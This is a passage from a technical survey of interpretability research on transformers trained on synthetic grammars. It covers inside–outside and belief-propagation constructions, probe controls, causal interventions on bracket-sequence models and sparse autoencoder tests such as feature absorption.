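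Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, constructed a transformer that runs the inside–outside algorithm on sentences of up to N words in 2N − 1 layers. The first half of the network computes inside probabilities for longer and longer spans, and the second half computes outside probabilities for shorter and shorter ones. Each layer needs one attention head for every hidden symbol. For a grammar taken from the Penn Treebank, with 1,600 hidden symbols and an average of 25 words per sentence, the construction needs about 50 layers of 1,600 heads. BERT, a language model that predicts masked words, has 12 layers of 12 heads.

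A smaller version of the construction uses 15 heads per layer, keeping only the most common hidden symbols and compressing their probabilities. It recovered much of the sentence structure, with an F1 score (a measure of the overlap between predicted and correct trees) of 71%, compared with 79% for the full algorithm. But it still needed about twice as many layers as the sentence has words.

Zhao and colleagues also proved that the inside–outside algorithm achieves the lowest possible loss for predicting masked words in text from a PCFG. Training to reduce this loss therefore favors outputs close to the algorithm's, but not necessarily the same steps.

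To look for the steps, they trained BERT-like models on sentences generated from the English grammar. These sentences have no meaning, so a probe can't use meaning to guess the syntax. Linear probes on a 12-layer model recovered trees with an F1 score of 71%, against 82% for the inside–outside algorithm and less than 41% for probes on the model's input embeddings. Other probes predicted the algorithm's span probabilities from the last layer. On treebank sentences, the correlation between a small two-layer probe's predictions and the true values was 0.93 for two-word spans and 0.77 for ten-word spans, compared with 0.88 and 0.51 for a linear probe.

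A probe can also learn the task instead of reading the answer from the model. Zhao and colleagues tested the tree probes for this by giving each word a random label and training probes to predict it. The two-layer probes were also better than the linear ones at predicting random labels, so part of their advantage on trees probably came from the probes' own learning.

A one-layer model has only one round of attention, so it can't build up long spans from shorter ones layer by layer. Yet the two-layer probe's correlations for such a model were 0.88 for two-word spans and 0.68 for ten-word spans. Probes can therefore find much of what the algorithm computes in a network that could not have followed its steps. The deeper models' higher scores suggest that they compute more of it, but don't show which procedure they use.

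### Changing the data to change the correct algorithm

Garnier-Brun and colleagues tested the outputs more severely by altering the data. Their strings have 16 tokens and come from a binary tree with four levels above the tokens. They chose a level and, given the root, generated its symbols independently of one another, while keeping each symbol's overall frequencies the same. They left the tree below that level unchanged. This filter removes the correlations that the intermediate branches above that level would have created.

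In the small grammar, label 1 produces xy or zx. With a filter at level 1, the first symbol (x or z) is chosen independently of the second (y or x), so label 1 can also produce xx. Label 2 can produce xx too, so the best classifier for the filtered data has to guess the label of aaaa. In the original data, aaaa always has label 2, but this classifier would still guess. It would be right on all the strings from xy, zx and yz and on half of those from xx, for an accuracy of 87.5%.

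Garnier-Brun and colleagues found the corresponding result in transformers. Networks trained on filtered data and tested on unfiltered data matched the accuracy of belief propagation designed for the filtered data. Networks trained on unfiltered data and tested on filtered data matched the accuracy of belief propagation designed for the full tree. In both cases, that algorithm was not the best one for the test data, so the networks seem to have learned the algorithm suited to their training data.

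The predicted probabilities also matched the exact ones, although the networks saw only the correct symbol during training, not its probability. The standard loss is lowest when a network predicts the true probabilities, so the match on ordinary test strings is not very surprising. Strings of random tokens are a more informative test because they are very unlike the training data. On these strings, the networks' probabilities still correlated strongly with the exact ones, though with more scatter, so the transformers approximate the algorithm's outputs well beyond typical strings.

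Garnier-Brun and colleagues also used the filtered algorithms to track the level-by-level learning described earlier. Early in training, the networks' predictions were closest to those of the most heavily filtered algorithm, and later they were closest to those of the less filtered ones. For varying trees, Parley calculated the later plateaus in the loss by running the inside–outside algorithm with only the lower rules known.

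The first plateau reflects the added loss when a network can't identify where the groups begin. In the grammar with eight symbols per level and a quarter of all pairs and triples permitted, about two tokens can complete a triple once its first two tokens are fixed, giving a loss of about 1 bit. But the last two tokens may instead form a pair, which has a different set of possible endings. A network that can't distinguish these cases has a loss of about 1.75 bits, and the transformers' loss first levelled off near that value. On strings made entirely of triples, it then fell towards 1 bit once the networks could identify the three tokens before the final group as a triple.

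Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to fill in masked tokens, then used small two-layer probes on each layer to predict the latent symbols above each token. The probes on the first layer were accurate for level 1, those on the second layer for levels 1 and 2, and so on. When a network had been trained on filtered data, probes on its last layer could recover the latent symbols only up to the level of the filter. This control makes it unlikely that the probes were computing the tree themselves.

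Four layers may seem too few, since the messages have to travel up four levels and back down. Garnier-Brun and colleagues showed how a transformer can avoid the return journey by preparing an answer for every possible parent in advance. Take aac again. The first layer can combine the third token, c, with the rules to make a table for the fourth:

- If the parent is x, no token fits.
- If the parent is y, the token is b.
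- If the parent is z, the token is a or c.

The same layer also identifies the first pair as x. The second layer determines that the parent of the last pair must be x or y, and the table then gives b. In a deeper tree, each further layer would update the table so that it depends on a symbol one level higher. This takes more memory, since the network has to store a table of v × v numbers instead of a message of v numbers. With four symbols and four levels, the construction needs 28 numbers per token, well within the 128 available in the trained networks. Garnier-Brun and colleagues present this as a plausible implementation rather than an exact account of what their networks do.

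Constructions for similar tasks differ widely. For a 16-token string from a binary tree, Garnier-Brun and colleagues' construction needs four layers, while Zhao and colleagues' needs 31. The existence of a construction is therefore poor evidence about which procedure a network has learned.

### A theoretical network with one message per layer

Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, arranged the messages of belief propagation into a theoretical network, which involves no training, and compared it layer by layer with transformers trained to predict the next token.

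Their grammar has four levels, pairs of symbols, four rules per symbol and 16 symbols per level (L = 4, s = 2, m = 4, v = 16). The theoretical network has 2L − 1 = 7 layers:

- Layers 1 to 3 compute the upward messages for levels 1 to 3 and keep the earlier ones.
- Layers 4 to 7 compute the downward messages for levels 3, 2, 1 and 0. The last of these is the probability of each possible next token.

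Doshi and colleagues fitted linear maps from each layer of the trained eight-layer transformers to each layer of the theoretical network and measured the errors. Low errors alone would be weak evidence, because neighbouring layers of the theoretical network share many messages, so they also predicted each theoretical layer from the others. The two sets of errors had a similar pattern, so the trained networks appear to encode the messages in about the expected order.

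The theoretical network matched the transformers better when it let each upward message fade by half at every layer after its use, instead of deleting it immediately. A transformer adds each layer's output to what is already there, so old information tends to remain. This is a reasonable explanation for the better match, but Doshi and colleagues chose the rate of fading because it fitted the transformers well, so the agreement is a little less impressive.

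The second comparison uses two artificial languages with the same upper rules but different lower rules and tokens, so a sentence and its translation share their upper latent symbols. If a network follows the seven steps, the two should have the most similar representations in the middle layers, where it has just computed the shared symbols, and less similar ones near the input and output. Doshi and colleagues measured this by finding each sentence's nearest neighbour within one language and checking how close the translations of the two sentences were to each other. The trained transformers roughly followed the predicted curve of similarity across layers, which also resembles the curve for pretrained multilingual models.

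These experiments match the algorithm to the network's representations as well as its outputs, and they cover more of the algorithm than probes for individual latent symbols do. But a linear map can find a message that the network no longer uses, or never used.

### Two algorithms for the same data

Transformers also learn procedures other than the seven-step one. Zhou, Wang and Yang (2026), in *How Transformers Represent Hierarchies*, constructed a transformer for binary grammars, with depth that grows logarithmically with string length, and found that trained networks closely resembled it. Early layers collect local patterns, and later layers combine them into a compact summary for predicting the next token.

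Doshi and colleagues describe this solution as a shortcut. It computes the same upward messages but replaces the downward pass with a single final update, so it takes L + 1 steps instead of 2L − 1. With four levels (L = 4), it takes five steps instead of seven.

The shortcut works because the tree is fixed. The position of the next token determines which subtrees are its relatives and where the network has stored their messages. Each downward update is a known function of the previous one and one upward message. Substituting each function into the next gives a single function of all the upward messages, which one transformer block can compute. The two algorithms therefore give the same prediction for every input, so researchers can't distinguish them by testing outputs, even with the filtering experiments, and have to look inside the network.

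Doshi and colleagues used the similarity between translations to tell which algorithm a trained network carries out. This similarity peaks in the middle layers in the seven-step algorithm and in the second-to-last layer in the shortcut. They trained many transformers, varying the size of the training set and the rate of code-switching, which is the probability that a subtree in one language is replaced by its counterpart in the other. Without code-switching, the networks matched the shortcut's curve better. At a rate of 10%, they consistently matched the seven-step algorithm's curve. At intermediate rates, the outcome also depended on the amount of training data.

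Their explanation is that mixed sentences require a network to determine which language's rules apply to each subtree, which favours an explicit downward pass. With enough mixed sentences, a probe trained to read a shared latent symbol in one language also worked in the other, and this transfer appeared at about the same point as the change in algorithm. The training set size needed for transfer was inversely proportional to the code-switching rate, so transfer depended on the number of mixed examples. Since the two changes coincided, it is hard to say whether the networks switched algorithms because they had to identify the language or because they had begun to represent both languages in the same way.

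Varying trees seem to have a similar effect. Parley trained three-layer transformers on a fixed three-level tree and found that each layer added one level. After the first layer, a linear probe could read the best prediction based on the lowest level of rules. After the second, it could read the best prediction based on two levels, and after the third, on all three.

On varying trees, the computation in Parley's six- and 12-layer transformers was split differently across the layers. By the middle of the network, probes could read the most abstract latent symbol tested, which covered the first nine tokens. The prediction of the last token then improved gradually through the second half. This is the order expected from an inside pass followed by an outside pass. Allen-Zhu and Li likewise concluded from probes and attention patterns that transformers trained on their cfg3 grammars use something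 like dynamic programming.

Depth complicates Parley's comparison, because the networks trained on the fixed tree had only three layers. Doshi and colleagues found that transformers with spare layers spread the same computation across them, so a deeper network may look different while using the same algorithm. But on varying trees, Parley's three-layer transformers never reached the lowest loss, even when they were wider and trained for about 10 million steps. Parley conjectures that varying trees need at least L + 1 layers, and found that going from 2L to 4L layers brought no improvement.

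Doshi and colleagues also trained transformers on a four-level grammar with two languages and trees of varying shape. Translations were again most similar in the intermediate layers, as expected if the network uses the longer algorithm. They conclude that varying trees require the full upward and downward computation. The similarity curve is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't rule out a shorter procedure. Parley leaves open how much the tree shapes must vary before the network changes its layout.

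### Interventions that could separate the algorithms

Zhao, Garnier-Brun, Parley, Doshi and their colleagues all observed their networks without changing the internal activations. Their evidence shows that the networks contain many of the algorithms' intermediate results, often in the right order, but it doesn't show that later layers depend on those results.

The intervention suggested earlier for classification would also work for next-token prediction. After the network reads aac, replacing its internal state for the first pair, x, with the state for y should change the prediction from b to an equal chance of a or c, because z always follows y.

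In a deeper tree, the timing of an intervention could also distinguish the two algorithms. The longer algorithm uses each upward message at only one step of the downward pass, so changing the message before that step should change the prediction, and changing it later should have no effect. In the shortcut, all the upward messages matter until the final update. A probe can't reveal this difference if old messages remain readable after use, and the gradual fading in the theoretical network suggests that they do.

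## Reading the tree from hidden states and attention

Researchers usually use probes to find latent symbols inside a network. With a known grammar, they can label every string correctly, so bad labels can't explain a failed probe. Interpreting a successful probe is harder because latent symbols are closely related to the tokens they produce and to one another.

### Why a probe can succeed without learning

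In the small grammar, a linear probe can find the level-1 symbols from the tokens alone, without any network. It can detect z in the first pair by adding 1 if the first token is c and subtracting 1 if the second token is b. The result is 1 for ca and cc, and 0 or less for the other four pairs. Similar sums detect x and y. A perfect level-1 probe would therefore reveal nothing about what a network had learned from this grammar.

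The label is a harder test, but a probe may find even the label in an untrained network. The grammar has only 16 strings, and an untrained layer with a few dozen random units will usually map them to 16 linearly independent vectors. A weighted sum of the units can then give each string any value, including its correct label. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* describes the same problem at the start of longer strings. Its grammar has 32 symbols per level and eight rules per symbol, so the first two tokens can form only 256 pairs, fewer than the 768 dimensions of the activations. At the second token, a probe can therefore read any property of the first pair, even from a random layer. Probing an untrained copy of the network shows how much of a score comes from this effect.

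Another control, introduced in Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), uses random labels. Zhao and colleagues' version shows how much a probe can achieve by itself. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Singh, 2026) describes a different version for networks trained on strings of brackets. The main probe predicts the depth, which is the number of open brackets. The control probe is trained on randomized depths but scored on the true ones. In results that Singh cites from Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn, the main probe's accuracy was 49 to 86 percentage points higher. A probe trained on randomized depths can predict the true ones only by chance, so this control shows that depth is readable at better than chance, but it doesn't measure how much the probe learned by itself.

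Neither control accounts for correlations between the latent symbols. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, a probe for a parent symbol recovered 11% to 23% of the parent's variation wherever the activations encoded its children. The remedy was to reverse the regression and predict the activations from all 63 symbols in the tree at once, including the tokens. This attributes to each symbol only the variation in the activations that the other symbols, taken one at a time, can't explain.

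A probe tests whether a symbol can be decoded from the activations, while the reversed regression measures how much of the variation in the activations the symbol accounts for. At some positions in the third layer, one level-3 symbol accounted for less than 10% of the variation, yet a probe could decode it almost perfectly.

### Latent symbols in the cfg3 models

Allen-Zhu and Li used probes on much longer strings with varying trees. They trained models the size of GPT-2 small (12 layers and 86 million parameters) on 4.9 billion tokens from each cfg3 grammar, then tried to predict the latent symbols above each token at every level.

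A model that reads from left to right can't identify a constituent (the stretch of tokens that one latent symbol produces) at its first token, because it hasn't read the rest. The probe therefore combines the last layer's activations from every position in the string. Fitting a separate weight for each of 768 activations at each of about 300 positions would be hard, so Allen-Zhu and Li used 16 "heads" that share weights across positions. These resemble attention heads, but how much they draw on each position doesn't depend on the tokens, so the prediction is still a weighted sum of the activations.

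The table gives the probe's accuracy on cfg3f, the hardest of the five main grammars, in per cent:

| Level | Standard GPT | GPT with relative attention | GPT with fixed attention | DeBERTa | Untrained GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 71.3 |
| 2 | 97.6 | 97.5 | 98.2 | 99.6 | 49.9 |
| 3 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 95.8 | 96.3 | 44.6 |
| 4 | 88.4 | 92.9 | 93.2 | 84.0 | 59.1 |
| 5 | 85.9 | 93.5 | 93.5 | 77.5 | 68.6 |

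The standard GPT encodes each token's absolute position, while the version with relative attention uses the distance between tokens. On cfg3b, the easiest of the five grammars, all the trained GPT models reached 100% at every level, while the untrained model reached 57% to 85%.

The untrained model's scores matter most near the root. On another grammar, cfg3h, they reached 93% at level 5. That level has only three possible symbols, and each covers a long stretch of the string, so a token's position alone may be a good clue. The significance of a 93% accuracy could therefore vary greatly between grammars.

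The same caution applies to probes that predict where constituents end. At level 5 of cfg3f, they were 99.7% accurate for the standard GPT and 99.4% for the untrained model. Few tokens end such a large constituent, so a probe that always predicts "no" is nearly always right. At level 2, where ends are more common, the scores were 98.3% and 85.6%, which is much better evidence of learning.

Allen-Zhu and Li then restricted the probe to the activations at a single token, or at that token and its immediate neighbours. At the last token of a constituent, the restricted probe accurately identified the constituent's symbol. Similarly, in the string abcb from the small grammar, the probe would find x at the second token, and both y and the label at the fourth. These are the first tokens at which a left-to-right model has seen the whole constituent.

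DeBERTa, a BERT-style model that predicts masked tokens from both sides, did as well as the GPT models up to level 3 but worse above it. At level 5 of cfg3f, it scored only nine percentage points above the untrained model. It also didn't store the higher symbols at the ends of their constituents. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that about 20 surrounding tokens are usually enough to fill in a masked one, so the model rarely needs the larger structure. The weakness depends on the grammar, since DeBERTa scored at least 99.7% at every level of cfg3b. Masked models can also learn every level of a shorter tree, as Garnier-Brun and colleagues found with strings of 16 tokens.

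The levels became readable in order during training, starting with the lowest. After 2,500 training steps, the standard GPT's accuracy was 99.5% at level 1 and 84% at level 2. At levels 4 and 5 it was 60% and 69%, about the same as for an untrained model on cfg3f. Accuracy at the lower levels continued to improve as the model learned the higher ones. Higher-level symbols were readable only in later layers.

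### Attention between the ends of constituents

If a model stores each constituent's symbol at its last token, it has to combine symbols from different positions to identify larger constituents. In abcb, x is complete at the second token and y at the fourth, so a model that computes the label at the fourth token has to retrieve x from the second.

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for this pattern in the attention weights, which determine how much information each position takes from earlier ones. The weights depended strongly on the distance between tokens, and different heads favoured different distances. After subtracting the average weight for each distance, they found that tokens at the ends of constituents attended most strongly to the nearest ends of earlier constituents. Dynamic programming needs these connections to combine neighbouring parts.

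This evidence is correlational, but Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models in which attention couldn't depend on the tokens. In the simplest, each of the eight heads in a layer averages a fixed number of previous tokens (1, 3, 7 and so on up to 255). Such a model can't pick out the ends of constituents, because its attention is the same for every string.

The model with fixed attention encoded the latent symbols of cfg3f as accurately as the model with relative attention. Its predictions were also closer to the true probabilities than those of the standard GPT. The average divergence, which is zero for a perfect model, was 0.0011 for fixed attention, 0.0046 for the standard GPT and 0.0004 for relative attention. A network can therefore encode the latent symbols without selective attention to constituent ends, although attention that responds to the tokens helps it predict closer to the true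 probabilities. Allen-Zhu and Li trained each model only once, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

The experiment shows what a network can do without selective attention. Finding out how ordinary models use selective attention would require a different test, in which the connections between constituent ends are blocked in a trained model.

### Layers and levels on a fixed tree

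On a fixed tree, *Deep Latents, Long Memory* gives a more precise picture of where each symbol is. It applied the reversed regression to a five-layer transformer trained on an RHM with five levels and strings of 32 tokens. In the first three layers, most of the variation at the end of a group came from the symbol that the group had just completed:

- In layer 1, the level-1 symbol accounted for 89% to 99% at the end of each pair.
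- In layer 2, the level-2 symbol accounted for 70% to 99% at the end of each group of four.
- In layer 3, the level-3 symbol accounted for 83% and 90% at the ends of the first and third groups of eight.

The pattern does not continue in layers 4 and 5. The first level-4 symbol is complete at the sixteenth token, but it accounted for only 7.5% of the variation in layer 4's activations at that token, while two of the level-2 symbols below it accounted for 29% and 22%. In layer 5, the activations increasingly reflected the output, and the next token accounted for up to 31% of the variation at some positions.

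Symbols also remained in the activations as long as they were useful for prediction. At the third token in layer 2, the parent of the first pair accounted for 49% of the variation and the current token for 34%. In the small grammar, the activations would hold both x and c after aac, the information needed to predict b. At the fourth token, the level-2 symbol replaced both.

The share of variation that couldn't be attributed to any single symbol was at most 2% in layer 1 but reached 46% in layer 3 and 67% in layer 5, so the later layers must encode combinations of symbols. All these figures come from one grammar and one training run.

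### No layer order in the percolation data

Brill and Carlson found no such order in networks trained on their taxonomic percolation data. They used residual networks with three blocks. The table gives the share of the variation in the targets that each method explained (R²):

| Method | One cluster | Many clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression (linear) | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.94 | 0.86 |
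| Residual network | 0.94 | 0.88 |

The large gap between the network and ridge regression shows that the task is nonlinear. To find out whether the networks represent the latents, Brill and Carlson trained probes to predict the value of every fifth latent on the path down from the top of a cluster's tree, as far as the 200th.

Probes on the activations had consistently lower errors than probes on the raw input. The difference was smallest for latents that covered many data points. Brill and Carlson suggest that these latents are easier to read directly from the points' coordinates. The errors were nearly the same in all three blocks. Probes for the running total of the latents along a path showed no trend across the layers either, so the networks don't appear to add up the latents level by level.

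The lower errors are only weak evidence that the networks learned the latents as separate variables. The target is a scaled sum of latents, so activations that help predict the target should also help predict the latents. The lowest errors came from the hidden units inside each block, and there are four times as many of these as there are activations passed between blocks. A probe on the hidden units would therefore have more inputs to predict from, even in an untrained network. Running the same probes on an untrained copy of the network would show how much training contributed.

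Several differences from the grammar experiments could explain the lack of layer order:

- **The task.** In the small grammar, a network that uses the tree has to identify x and y before it can combine them into label 1. A percolation point's coordinates determine all its latents at once. The nearest-neighbour method also predicts the target well without using any latents.
- **The architecture.** The residual network receives all of a point's coordinates together, whereas a transformer has to gather information from separate tokens. The network also has only three blocks, while an average point in the single cluster has about 560 latents above it. It couldn't have used one block per level, although a rough order from small to large groups was still possible.
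- **The kind of hierarchy.** In a taxonomy, the smallest category already determines all the larger ones, so a network doesn't have to identify them in any particular order.

The kind of hierarchy doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, since Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta found that one layer was enough for sparse grammars, even though these are compositional. Layer order seems more likely when a network has to finish one step before it can begin the next. That fits the task explanation, but the percolation experiments changed the task, architecture and hierarchy together. Training the same residual network on RHM strings would help separate their effects. If the levels then appeared in order, the architecture alone couldn't explain the percolation result.

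### Changing what the probes find

Probes can't show whether a network uses the information they read. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles on transformers' syntactic abilities and found that only 19% used interventions.

The most direct intervention would be to swap x for z, as suggested earlier. The closest experiments from 2025 and 2026 changed simpler variables. Singh trained one-layer transformers to predict which tokens could come next in strings with up to eight kinds of brackets. Different kinds could cross, as in ([)], so the hidden variables were separate depth counters rather than symbols in a single tree.

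Singh removed a depth probe's main direction from the final activations. With six kinds of brackets, the share of strings the network predicted without errors fell to nearly zero. Removing random directions had no effect.

The output layer therefore uses the information in that direction. But the change came after the attention and feedforward layers had run, so it doesn't show whether they use depth. The result is also not very surprising. A closing bracket is allowed only when the depth is above zero, so the final activations must at least encode whether it is.

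Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found almost the opposite for properly nested brackets. To choose the right closing bracket, a network has to track the most recent bracket that is still open. Probes on their two-layer transformers could also read the depth and the distance between brackets in the tree, though less accurately, with correlations between predicted and true values of 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance.

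Removing the depth direction had no effect on accuracy in their harder tests. The table gives the change in accuracy on bracket pairs at least ten tokens apart after other interventions:

| Intervention | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Remove two directions that encode distance | 0 |
| Remove two random directions | −20 |
| Block attention to the matching opening bracket | −97 |
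| Block attention to a random token | −1 |

The first two results come from the basic version of the task, and the last two from harder versions. Random directions did more damage than the distance directions, so the part of the activations the probe found mattered unusually little at that point.

The networks may still use depth or distance. When Sharma and colleagues also removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys, the vectors from which a network calculates its attention, the share of attention on the correct bracket fell by 78 to 89 percentage points. The probes were trained on the final block's activations, where attention had already retrieved the bracket, so removing the information there may have been too late to matter. The query and key tests removed at least eight directions, and they too should be compared with removing random directions, because random removals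 were so damaging in the first experiment.

Sharma and colleagues also ran the networks on strings in which an opening bracket had the wrong type. They copied in activations from the correct string at the position where the network predicts the closing bracket. Copying them before the second layer's attention step didn't correct the prediction, but copying them afterwards always did. The later copy had to work, because the rest of the calculation depends only on the copied activations. The earlier failure shows that the bracket's type reaches that position only through the second layer's attention. One network trained from a different random start used the first layer instead.

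In a third experiment, described in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) gave networks a string generated by a PCFG, followed by a query about one of its tokens, the key. The correct answer was the value, another token associated with the key but not necessarily next to it. They changed the key, then restored the original activations one position at a time.

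In a flat version of the task, changing the key reduced a transformer's probability for the correct answer from 100% to about 5%. Restoring the activations at the value brought it back to 100%, while restoring them at the query didn't help. The transformer had therefore linked the key to the value before the query arrived. Arora and colleagues found the same mechanism on the hierarchical version. However, this intervention traced the identity of a visible token, not a latent symbol.

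Removing a direction can also disturb information correlated with the intended variable. *H-Probes* (2026) removed decoded tree structure from language models and found consistent effects on tree tasks, but warns that these effects don't fully establish which variables the models use. Replacing one symbol with another is a stricter test because the grammar predicts a specific new output rather than just a loss of accuracy.

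The activations in *Deep Latents, Long Memory* suggest two difficulties with such a test on an RHM. A symbol can remain in the activations at several positions, so a network might recover the original symbol from a position the researcher did not change. Later layers also encode combinations of symbols, so a change that turns x into z in one string may not do so in another.

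## Testing sparse autoencoders where the answer is known

Data with a known hierarchy give researchers a list of true variables against which to check the latent units of a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

Researchers test SAEs in two ways. In one, they train a network on strings from a grammar and then train an SAE on the network's activations. The activations come from a trained network, but if no latent unit matches a symbol, the SAE may have missed the symbol or the network may never have represented it. In the other, they produce artificial activations without using a network. They invent features, give each one a direction, arrange some of them in trees, and add up the directions of the active features. They know the correct dictionary exactly, but trained networks may not produce activations like these.

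### SAEs on networks trained on grammars

Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained transformers with two blocks on three PCFGs:

- Dyck-2 produces properly nested brackets of two types.
- Expr produces arithmetic expressions in which each operator comes before its one, two or three inputs.
- English produces simple subject–verb–object sentences from six parts of speech, with ten words each.

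Each transformer generated valid strings more than 99% of the time. Menon and colleagues trained SAEs on the output of the first block and searched for latent units that matched variables in the grammars.

For Expr, the obvious variable is the number of expressions still needed to complete the string. In "plus 3 minus 5", which means 3 + (−5), this count starts at 1. "Plus" fills that place but takes two inputs, so the count rises to 2. The 3 lowers it to 1, "minus" leaves it at 1 because it takes one input, and the 5 lowers it to 0, which ends the string. One latent unit was active when the count was exactly 1, with a correlation of 0.97. In Dyck-2, a unit was active when at least 11 brackets were open, with a correlation of 0.92. In English, the SAEs had units for adverbs (0.999), adjectives (0.99), verbs (0.96) and conjunctions (0.93).

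The high correlations in English are less impressive than they look, because a part of speech is the lowest latent symbol in the tree and can be identified from the word alone, just as x can be identified from the pairs aa and ab in the small grammar. Menon and colleagues list no English units for noun phrases or verb phrases. The units for counts and bracket depth are better evidence, because these variables depend on the preceding string.

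The results also varied greatly with the training settings. Menon and colleagues replaced the first block's output with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how often the network still produced valid strings. They compared two ways of keeping the number of active units low. One adds a penalty on the units' total activation (an L1 penalty), and the other keeps only the k most active units (top-k). The table gives the range, in per cent, across four ways of normalizing the data:

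| Grammar | L1 penalty | Top-k |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2 | 0.0–0.01 | 0.06–50.02 |
| Expr | 0.06–33.31 | 0.0–99.88 |
| English | 0.01–1.13 | 0.37–92.46 |

For Expr, top-k SAEs reached 99.88% without normalization and 0.0% when both the input and the reconstruction were normalized. Each figure is an average over several dictionary sizes and sparsity levels, some of them probably poor choices, so a researcher who tuned the SAE would do better than most of these averages. But natural text has no list of true variables to guide the tuning.

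Menon and colleagues then tested whether the networks used the information in these units. They gave the Expr network four unfinished strings, which needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and clamped the counting unit to zero, to its highest value or to the negative of that value. The network generated exactly the required number of expressions every time. Clamping the adjective unit in the English network did not visibly change the mix of parts of speech or the number of grammatical sentences.

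The network must still track the count somehow, or it couldn't finish the strings correctly. Menon and colleagues clamped only one unit at a time, so other units in the dictionary may have carried the same information. Either way, a correlation of 0.97 did not identify a unit that controlled the behaviour.

### Training units to affect the output

To find units that do affect the output, Menon and colleagues added a term to the SAE's training loss. For each token, they took the SAE's code (its list of unit activations) and found the most similar code in the same string. They mixed the two codes in random proportions and ran the rest of the network on the mixture. The new term penalizes any difference between the resulting output and the same mixture of the two original outputs. Gradual changes in the code should therefore cause proportionate changes in the output.

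SAEs trained this way had units for adjectives, verbs and adverbs whose effects matched the grammar. For example, increasing an adjective unit's activation made nouns more likely, since only a noun can follow an adjective. However, the share of grammatical sentences dropped sharply as soon as the mix of parts of speech changed noticeably. For Dyck-2 and Expr, these SAEs had no interpretable units.

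Menon and colleagues attribute this to the new term being zero if the rest of the network is linear. The term therefore favours units that act through the feedforward layers, which are closer to linear than attention. They checked this by clamping an adjective unit and passing on only part of the resulting change. Passing on the change in the feedforward output almost reproduced the full effect, while passing on the change in the attention output had almost no effect.

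Adjectives, verbs and adverbs are also the parts of speech that determine what can come next without help from earlier words. What can follow a noun depends on whether it is the subject or the object, so the network needs attention to distinguish the two. It also needs attention to compute bracket depth and the count in Expr. The added term therefore works best for the variables that depend least on the rest of the tree.

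### The geometry that an SAE assumes

An SAE's type also limits what it can find. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compared four types on a transformer trained on the same English grammar. In ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, a unit is active when a weighted sum of the network's activations exceeds a threshold, so it can separate a concept from the others only with a flat boundary. A TopK SAE uses the same number of units for every input, even if some concepts need more dimensions than others. Hindupur and colleagues designed the fourth type, SpaDE, to avoid both restrictions. Its units represent points rather than directions, and an input activates a variable number of the nearest ones.

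They scored how well each unit detected a part of speech by F1, which combines precision (how often the part of speech is present when the unit is active) with recall (how often the unit is active when the part of speech is present). SpaDE's best units had a perfect F1 of 1. The best ReLU and JumpReLU units scored lower, and their best sparsity level differed between parts of speech. TopK SAEs needed a different k to reconstruct each part of speech well. A poor score can therefore come from the SAE even when the network contains the information.

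This grammar was easy for SpaDE in one respect, because each word has only one part of speech. Hindupur and colleagues deliberately studied concepts that exclude one another, and they expect overlapping concepts to behave differently. In a taxonomy, a category and its subcategory are present together, so training an ordinary SAE favors hiding the broader category.

### Feature absorption

In a simple example, the parent feature is "starts with S" and the child feature is "is the word *short*". Their directions, p and c, have length 1 and are at right angles. The child is active only when the parent is, so the possible activations are 0, p and p + c.

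An SAE with two latent units could use the directions p and c. It could also use p and (p + c)/√2, which is the combined direction scaled to length 1:

| Input | Units for p and c | Units for p and (p + c)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| p | First unit 1 | First unit 1 |
| p + c | Both units 1, total 2 | Second unit √2, total about 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both inputs perfectly. For p + c, the second dictionary uses one active unit instead of two, and the total activation falls from 2 to √2. SAE training rewards sparsity, so it favours the second dictionary, even though the unit for "starts with S" no longer activates on "short".

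An ordinary SAE can do this with two weighted sums. For an activation h, the first unit computes h·p − h·c, which is 1 for p and 0 for p + c. The second computes √2(h·c), which is 0 for p and √2 for p + c. The first unit still adds p to the reconstruction, but it now activates only when p is present without c.

The same two units can't reconstruct the child when it occurs alone. To produce c, the SAE would have to subtract p from the combined direction, but latent units can't be negative. Its closest approximation is (p + c)/2, which leaves a squared error of 1/2, half the squared length of c.

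In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect feature absorption and demonstrated it with four features at right angles in 50 dimensions. One feature was active 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When all four were independent, an SAE with four units recovered them perfectly. The researchers then made one of the rarer features (the child) occur only with the common one (the parent), while keeping the child's frequency at 5%. The parent's unit no longer responded when the child was present, and the child's unit took on the direction of both. The other two features were unaffected. At these frequencies, absorption lowers the average total activation of the parent and child units from 0.30 to 0.27.

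Only the dependence between the two features changed, so this experiment isolates the effect of hierarchy. But the flat result also depends on the SAE having no spare units. With a third unit, a dictionary of p, c and (p + c)/√2 could reconstruct every combination exactly, and merging would reduce the total activation even for independent features.

Chanin and colleagues looked for the same effect in language models using first letters, where the right answer is obvious. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a unit seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It did not activate on "short", but a unit for that word did. The "short" unit's direction was only about a fifth as closely aligned with "starts with S" as the main unit's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Deleting the "short" unit had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to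 name the first letter. When they first removed the "starts with S" component from the unit, deleting the unit no longer had a significant effect.

"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. The paper's count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where several units share the absorbed feature or the main unit is only weakly active.

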